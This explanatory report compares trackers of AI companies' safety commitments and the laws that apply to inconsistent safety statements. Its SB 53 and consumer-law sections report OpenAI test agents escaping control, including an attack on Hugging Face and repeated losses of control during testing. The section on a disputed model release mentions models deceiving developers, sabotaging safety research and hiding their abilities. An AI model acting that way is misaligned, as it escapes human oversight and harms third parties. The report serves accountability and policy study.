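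## Which trackers exist, and how far can their scores be trusted?

A tracker is a public record of commitments, with judgments on whether companies have kept them. Several exist, and their scores can seem badly inconsistent. For example, OpenAI got 83% from one and a C from another. Much of the difference comes from what each tracker measures and how it scores a company that has said nothing.

### Scoring the White House commitments

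*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments. Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The eight commitments were too vague to score directly, so the study split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each taken from the text. For example, companies promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. The three indicators for this promise are whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

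For each indicator, the researchers searched what the company had published by the end of 2024, including blog posts, technical reports and policies. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it met the indicator and 0 if they didn't. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, then settled their disagreements with the help of the other two researchers.

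A company's percentage is the number of indicators it passed, divided by 30. OpenAI came first with 25, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with four. The average in the published results was 53.3%, although the averages in the abstracts of different versions range from 52% to 54%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
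| Attack models to find their weaknesses | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Because every indicator counts equally, the commitment on public reporting has more than three times as much influence on the total as the one on rewarding outsiders. If the eight commitments counted equally instead, Microsoft would overtake Google, 74% to 72%, and the average would fall to 49%.

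The study's most quoted result is the average score of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. But one of the 11 is Palantir, which doesn't develop frontier models and so may have no such weights to protect. In the detailed results of the longer version, Wang and colleagues passed Palantir on all three indicators by default, which raises the average to 23%. Both averages are low, but they differ by six percentage points because of one company to which the promise hardly applies.

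The same default rule explains much of the 92% score for marking AI-generated content. Companies whose models make no audio or images passed all four indicators automatically. Four of Anthropic's 24 passes came this way. Excluding those four indicators, it would have passed 20 of 26, or 76.9%, almost the same as Google's 76.7%.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If each passed about 53% of the indicators, they would have agreed on about half by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be roughly 0.5, well below the usual benchmark of 0.8. The final scores should be more reliable because all four researchers discussed the disagreements, but a gap of one indicator between two companies still means very little.

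### What a zero means when a company is silent

OpenAI scored zero on detecting insider threats, with the explanation "No evidence found." The entry cites a news article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". OpenAI may well have had an insider risk programme or been building one, but press reports didn't count. Anthropic passed because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one. Neither score shows how well the company guards against insider threats.

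Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights perfectly but told nobody how would have kept its promise and scored zero. They argue that it is fair to judge companies on public evidence because the commitments were prominent and public. They also point out that at least one company met each security indicator, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping thieves. That is a good reason to ask for more disclosure, but a zero still doesn't show that a company broke its promise.

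Each score is best read as a minimum. If the companies' own documents are right, OpenAI did at least 83% of what the indicators cover, and Apple did at least 13%. Either company could have done more without publishing it, so the study shows that OpenAI published far more evidence than Apple, but it can't show that OpenAI kept more of its promises.

A pass can also be misleading. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew this, but they credited any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. They question whether such vague promises mean much at all.

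Other trackers treat silence differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) doesn't grade companies on how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. On whistleblowing, its reviewers disagreed about what silence meant. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral, while others considered it significant that nobody had reported retaliation against staff there. All three companies got an F for governance.

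On a tracker that counts missing documents as failures, a company that publishes less can score lower even if its safety work hasn't changed. This matters more as companies become less transparent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the transparency of the large models behind AI products declined in 2025, after improving the year before.

A tracker could avoid much of the problem by adding "unknown" to its two answers, "kept" and "not kept". It could also ask the companies. Wang and colleagues recount that MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024 how they had met each commitment, and six replied. The replies were brief and self-reported, but outsiders learn more from a company's refusal to answer a direct question than from a missing web page.

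### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, looks more narrowly at what companies' safety frameworks commit them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria carry different weights.

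The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it, reducing the risk, and governance. Companies can earn partial credit on each criterion. For example, Anthropic scored 75% on whether it has an executive responsible for risk, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% because they mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. The median score on this criterion was zero. For every score, the study gives quotations from the framework, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so anyone can check it.

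Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the nuclear and aviation industries have had decades to develop their methods. According to the study, low scores may be natural in such a young field.

So the researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, weighted equally. Alder scores 60% on the first and 0% on the second, and a rival scores 0% and 40%. Their totals are 30% and 20%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score (60 + 40) / 2 = 50%. For the real frameworks, the result was 54%, three times the median.

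| Group of criteria | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting and measuring acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |

This undermines the excuse that better commitments are impractical, since some company has already made each of them. The argument is strongest for governance, where a company could appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without waiting for new science. The 54% is probably a little too high, though, because the highest of 12 scores on each criterion will tend to be one that the assessors marked too generously. A practice that suits one company also may not suit another.

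Even a score of 54% would leave a lot missing. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified.

The study also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. It concludes that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

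A high rating from SaferAI wouldn't show that a company follows its framework, because the study measures only whether a written commitment is present and how complete it is. The study's figures predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so the 34% isn't a rating of the present policy. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### The Seoul Tracker

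The watchdog group The Midas Project checks the promises companies made at Seoul. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker grades each company's published safety policy as written and, where there is evidence, how the company has implemented it. When the deadline for publishing a framework passed in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise.

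This is a more direct test of a promise than SaferAI's. A company that had published no framework by the deadline had broken its promise, so here a missing framework is evidence. But the tracker's scores also depend on the quality of what companies published, which involves more opinion. Meta had published a framework by the deadline, so it can't be on the list for missing it altogether and shouldn't be grouped with companies that had produced nothing.

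The Midas Project also credited many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

The Midas Project intended to update the tracker as companies published and revised their policies, but the February 2025 results are a snapshot from just after the deadline. They predate OpenAI's revision that April and Anthropic's rewrite a year later. Anyone citing a grade should therefore give its date and check which version of the policy it covers.

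### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest of the trackers and the one most likely to make headlines. The institute publishes it twice a year. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, news reports and safety tests. They also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

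Seven outside experts then read the evidence, and each graded the areas they knew best from A to F, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
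| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Zhipu | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades make small differences look larger. A C+ is worth 2.3 points and the scorecard seems to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though the same report gives it a C+ elsewhere. If five experts graded an area and one of them raised OpenAI from a C to a C+, its score would rise by 0.06 in that area and 0.01 overall. Two such changes would have given OpenAI a C+.

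A company's grade could also drop between editions without any change in its behaviour. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but the July edition added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. Larger movements, such as xAI's fall from fourth to seventh, are harder to attribute to changes in the method.

The index's most important finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The companies' policies support the general finding, although some companies gave up much more than others in their rewrites.

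Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's page for the index that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh reading, because the companies' policies mostly leave open whether they would do this.

The panel's views matter because the experts have so much discretion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panellists share serious concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. One panellist runs Encode, the advocacy group whose Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's draft bill. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, and they worked unpaid. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check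 whether one harsh grader lowered a company's score.

Some indicators measure whether a company agrees with a cause more than whether it keeps its promises. One is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could do badly on both even if it had kept all its promises.

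Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, and that the businesses using those models can add the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to marking Mistral down for lacking a control that its customers supply, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework. Mistral had promised one at Seoul, and Meta, which is also known for downloadable models, had published one.

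The institute acknowledges the main weakness of its evidence, which is that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. It has also tried to reduce bias by giving the experts a summary of Chinese law, so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by whether they publish Western-style policies.

### Other records

The evaluation group METR compares companies' safety policies without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what 12 companies' policies contain, and a companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records when each company published and last updated its policy. The lack of scores makes these less useful to a journalist who wants a ranking, but more useful to someone comparing two policies, because there is no weighting to dispute.

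The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, handles the reports that companies submit under the G7's Hiroshima code. In September 2025 it published an overview of the first reports. The companies write their own answers, so the overview reliably shows what they say about risk management but is weak evidence that they do it.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed a pledge that Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies made in February 2024 to limit deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The review looked back at a single pledge about one year, so it isn't a running record.

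AI Lab Watch, a site by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, once offered some of the most detailed assessments of the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute says he last updated it in September 2025, so it is now a historical record. The institute still used the site's list of safety research as a starting point for the index.

Companies also track their own promises. Wang and colleagues found progress reports from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Inflection and Salesforce, but didn't always accept the claims in them. Meta counted publishing documents about its models as sharing information with other companies, but the researchers gave credit only for information that wasn't already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a scheme that pays people who find security flaws, but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI.

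They praised Anthropic's commitments page for listing every promise and the actions meant to fulfil it. This saves outsiders a lot of searching. But Anthropic decides which actions count, and the page has no column for promises it has failed to keep.

### Why one company can have several ranks

| Tracker | What it measures | Evidence | Latest date | Who runs or funds it | How companies can respond |
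|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House study (Wang and colleagues) | Published proof of keeping eight commitments | Companies' own documents | Evidence to December 2024; one-off | University researchers; a Stanford fellowship funded one | No reply stage; all scores and reasons published |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Strength of written frameworks | Framework texts | July 2026 | Non-profit | Can dispute published scores and quotations |
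| Seoul Tracker (The Midas Project) | Whether policies meet the Seoul promise | Policies, and practice where known | Results of February 2025 | Non-profit | Invites feedback |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Safety practices in general | Public sources, safety tests and a survey | July 2026; twice a year | Non-profit; unpaid experts | Survey beforehand, corrections afterwards |
| Policy comparison (METR) | Contents of safety policies; no scores | Policy texts | 2025 | Non-profit | No score to contest |
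| Hiroshima overview (OECD) | What companies report to the G7 process | Companies' own answers | September 2025 | Member governments | Companies write the answers |
| Anthropic's commitments page | Its own promises and actions | Its own account | July 2026 | Anthropic | Written by the company |

"Non-profit" is a legal status that doesn't identify an organisation's donors, so a careful reader should look them up before relying on its ranking.

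OpenAI scored one indicator higher than Anthropic in the White House study but lower in the AI Safety Index. These results can both be right because the two trackers measure different things. The study scores companies on the evidence they publish about actions that the White House chose in 2023. The index also covers how a company is governed, what harm its products have done and how it would control far more powerful models. Within the index, OpenAI came first for assessing risks and Anthropic led the other five areas.

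Scores from different trackers can't be compared directly. Anthropic's 80% in the White House study is a share of fairly modest promises, while its 34% from SaferAI comes from comparing its policy with methods from nuclear power stations. The lower score doesn't mean that Anthropic got worse or that SaferAI is biased against it.

The trackers also cover different sets of companies. Microsoft came fourth of 16 in the White House study but isn't in the index, because the institute concentrates on companies that have released the most capable models. Mistral came last in the index but isn't in the White House study, because it never made those commitments.

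Only four companies appear in both the study and the index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Both rank them in the same order, except that the top two swap places. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two trackers are less independent than they look, since both give higher scores to companies that publish a lot. The index also took its criteria for safety frameworks, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI. If SaferAI had misread a policy, the experts on the index's panel might have repeated the mistake.

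The scores seem most trustworthy for broad differences, such as the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek in what they publish about safety. They are least trustworthy for close rankings and for practices that companies have good reason to keep secret.

### What a tracker of audiences would need

None of these trackers systematically compares what a company tells one audience with what it tells another. The Seoul Tracker does this in part, because it compares a promise to governments with a policy written for the public. But it is designed to assess whether the policy fulfils the promise, and it doesn't cover what the company told investors or legislators.

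The AI Safety Index comes closest. It found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their position on legislation. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. But the finding rests on the experts' overall judgement. The index has one indicator for what leaders say about extreme risks and another for lobbying, but it grades the whole area together and doesn't pair particular statements or classify how they differ.

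Much of the material for a proper comparison already exists. SaferAI has published quotations from 12 companies' frameworks, and the White House study gives its sources and its reasons for every score. These would fill much of the column for what companies tell the public. Somebody would still have to add columns for governments, legislators and investors, record when each statement was in force, and then match and classify the claims.

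Finding the documents would be harder than comparing them. Four audiences form six pairs, so covering nine companies and ten subjects would take 9 × 10 × 6 = 540 comparisons. That would be manageable, since two of the researchers on the White House study each scored 480 combinations.

A company that publishes nothing scores zero in the White House study, but it would get a perfect score in a count of contradictions because it would have no statements to compare. DeepSeek might therefore score better than Anthropic on such a count. A tracker that compares what companies tell different audiences would have to publish, beside each company's result, how many of its 60 comparisons had a statement on both sides.

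## When does an inconsistency break the law?

No general law requires a company to tell everybody the same thing. To win a case over an inconsistency, somebody has to show that a particular law applies to one of the statements, for example because it was false, was legally binding, or left out something its audience was entitled to know. The other statement usually serves only as evidence.

Suppose Alder tells customers that its safeguards have passed every test, but tells investors that they failed a test last month. The statement to investors breaks no law if it is true. But it helps prove that the claim to customers was false and that Alder knew this, so consumer law may apply to that claim. If the two statements differed only in scope or strength, both could be true, and comparing them would prove very little.

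| Law | What the claimant must prove | Who can bring a case | Maximum penalty or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer broke its own framework, or made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
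| EU AI Act | A provider broke its duties or gave the Commission misleading information, at least negligently | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US FTC Act | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or deceptive | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | $2,500 per violation in prosecutors' cases; refunds |
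| US Securities Act, section 11 | The filing for a share sale contained a material untruth or misleading omission | People who bought those shares | Their losses, measured from no more than the offer price |
| US securities fraud rule (10b-5) | The speaker misled investors knowingly or recklessly | Investors who lost money; the SEC | Investors' losses; penalties in SEC cases |

### California's SB 53

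Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework broke a promise, but probably not a law written to cover such promises. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The term covers any company that has used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

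The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally, but the company decides what to do about each. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts AI companies to design their own safeguards because the companies have much of the relevant expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check the companies' claims.

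SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company can therefore follow the new rules for a few weeks before the public sees them. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", but the law still allows a company to abandon a safeguard openly.

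The answer also depends on which document counts as the framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy but not in its compliance framework, it would probably not break this part of SB 53. A prosecutor could argue that the policy is also a framework, since the law defines one as any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, but that argument seems untested.

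The law's ban on false statements is more useful for comparing what a company tells different audiences. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban isn't limited to statements made to California or to the public. If Alder gave investors and a British ministry contradictory accounts of its safeguards against biological weapons, at least one account would be false, and California's attorney general could in principle act on it.

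The ban does not apply if the company made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Alder would probably be protected if it reported that a safeguard worked and later discovered a flaw in a test that its staff had reasonably trusted, but not if its executives had already read a memo describing the flaw. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added this exception late in the bill's passage, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

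The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so a large developer that breaks its own framework can't use it as a defence, although the penalty depends on how serious the violation was. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break SB 53 but could not be fined under it.

Some people worry that the ban will make companies say less about catastrophic risk, since saying less lowers their chance of being punished for a false statement. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, though it doesn't require executives to speak candidly about risk in interviews.

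The definitions in SB 53, California's AI safety law, leave out many serious events. A company has to report an incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The state said the attack did not meet that threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to make it stricter.

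### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

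OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company argued that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" on this point, and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

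OpenAI also said that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no definitive test for this, so it relied on indirect tests and the opinion of its internal experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomous work, so the company couldn't be sure that the new one lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode also rejected the claim of ambiguity, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

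The case depends mainly on what OpenAI's framework required on the day of the release. If it required the safeguards for every model with high cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't would not be a defence, because the good-faith exception doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework. OpenAI also couldn't change the framework just by explaining it differently in a safety report, because SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change to publish the modified framework with a justification.

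But if the text allows both readings, a court might hesitate to punish OpenAI for choosing one. Accepting that defence too easily would reward companies for writing vague frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since companies write the rules themselves and may change them.

The attorney general's office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty or ruling on the allegation seems to have followed. The absence of either doesn't clear OpenAI, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty and he doesn't have to explain why he hasn't.

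### New York and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

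Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version closely follows California's SB 53, drops the ban on releases and cuts the penalties to a tenth of the original ones. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has broken it yet.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder had a turnover of €10 billion, the European Commission could fine it up to €300 million, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office on 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, evaluate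 a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

If a company signs the EU's Code of Practice and then ignores it, the Commission can fine the company only by showing that it broke the AI Act. A company that signs can point to the Code to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission takes its commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. It loses that advantage if it ignores the Code. A company that refused to sign, as Meta did, faces the same fines for breaking the Act.

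The Act also lets the Commission fine a company for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This gives the AI Office a reason to read what companies tell investors. If Alder told the office that none of its safeguards had failed, and its prospectus from the same month described a failure, the Commission could fine Alder for the answer without proving that its model was dangerous. Only the Commission can impose these fines, but businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider.

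In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the digital omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems, but it didn't propose delaying the fines for general-purpose models. The Commission doesn't seem to have fined a frontier developer yet. That isn't surprising after four months, since it must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Models that were on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

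### Statements to officials and legislators

Companies tell governments a great deal outside these reporting systems. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, even if the statement isn't made under oath. Alder could therefore commit a crime if it told the Commerce Department's testers that a model had passed a test it had failed.

The same offence covers much less of what a company tells Congress. It applies to formal investigations and some administrative matters, but not to ordinary lobbying, and the First Amendment strongly protects the right to ask legislators for a law. The draft bill Anthropic gave to congressional offices contradicted its public position on pre-emption, but a proposal for a law is neither true nor false. The contradiction probably broke no law, though it made people trust the company somewhat less.

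### Consumer law

The FTC can act against a company whose claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. But consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to win refunds for them. The FTC's first case against a company often ends with an order to stop, and the company risks a fine of more than $50,000 for each later violation of the order.

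In 2024 the FTC brought such a case against DoNotPay, which sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to tell past subscribers about the limits of the service, and to stop comparing it with a professional's work unless it had evidence.

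DoNotPay's customers were paying for the ability it had advertised, so the claim was clearly material. Many safety commitments are harder to fit into consumer law. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot for homework help probably didn't choose it because the company had promised the British government that it would test for biological weapons risks. A claim that the chatbot is safe for children is much more likely to have influenced the purchase.

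State laws give prosecutors more options. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers far more than catastrophic risk. It also lets prosecutors treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so they could still use SB 53 in such a case.

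The complaint is mostly about a gap between what OpenAI said and what it did. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

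If these facts are right, they are strong evidence that the monitoring was poor. To prove deception, Bonta also has to show that the public assurances were specific enough to mislead people. "We monitor our models closely" could be an exaggeration that nobody relies on, whereas "our test environment has no route to the internet" would be a checkable claim. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so California could lose the deception claim and still win an order requiring OpenAI to change its testing.

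OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company said that it took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint, however, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted letters. Bonta had said in September that his team was looking closely at both Anthropic and OpenAI (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

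Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June. Its complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. This is closer to a typical consumer case than California's, because ChatGPT's users are the people who would have wanted to know about those warnings. No court has yet ruled in either suit on whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

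The FTC may follow the states. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, October 2026) mentions reports that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a voluntary code of conduct that it tells them it follows. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and breaking it must be likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy. A company that advertised its signature on a safety code could therefore face action from national consumer authorities, even if nobody enforced the code itself. Most of the Seoul text would fail this test because its wording is too loose, but the promise to publish a framework by a set date might pass.

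### Securities law

Investors have stronger rights than consumers, especially when a company first sells shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers registration statements such as Anthropic's S-1. Buyers have to show that the filing contained an untrue statement of an important fact, or was misleading because it left a fact out. They usually don't have to prove that they read the passage or that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

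This is much easier to prove than fraud under Rule 10b-5, which covers false statements about shares both before and after they start trading. Investors who sue under that rule must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. The SEC can bring a case without proving reliance or loss. The rule can apply to statements in an essay or interview, so a chief executive who makes a false claim about safety to the general public may also be misleading shareholders.

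#### Opinions, praise and forecasts

Companies often describe safety as a matter of belief. In its 2015 Omnicare decision, the US Supreme Court explained when a statement of belief can mislead. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments under some of those contracts. The Court held that an honest opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong.

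An opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the government disagrees. Suppose Alder writes in its prospectus, "We believe our safeguards are adequate." If its own testers had reported that the safeguards were inadequate and Alder left that out, investors could have a case even if its executives sincerely believed the statement. One dissenting engineer probably wouldn't be enough, since investors know that companies weigh conflicting views.

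Courts also dismiss suits based on a company's praise of itself if it is too vague for any reasonable investor to rely on. The insurer Cigna told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the law, and regulators later found serious failures. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the company because it thought the statement too generic to count as a guarantee. A court would almost certainly treat "We take safety seriously" the same way, but not a specific claim such as "an outside laboratory tests every model before release." Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

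A 1995 law shields a public company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company gives meaningful warnings with the forecast, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The law excludes initial public offerings, so it didn't protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus, though courts can still protect a forecast surrounded by specific warnings under an older doctrine. The law can protect forecasts Anthropic has made since its shares began trading in November 2026.

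A warning can also mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors, which included warnings about such problems, had not materially changed. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue on these grounds, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The case gives companies a strong reason to update their warnings once a risk has become real, as Anthropic did in its November amendments.

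#### Cases about AI

The SEC's first cases over exaggerated claims about AI were against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system to pick investments, but it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In March 2024 Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

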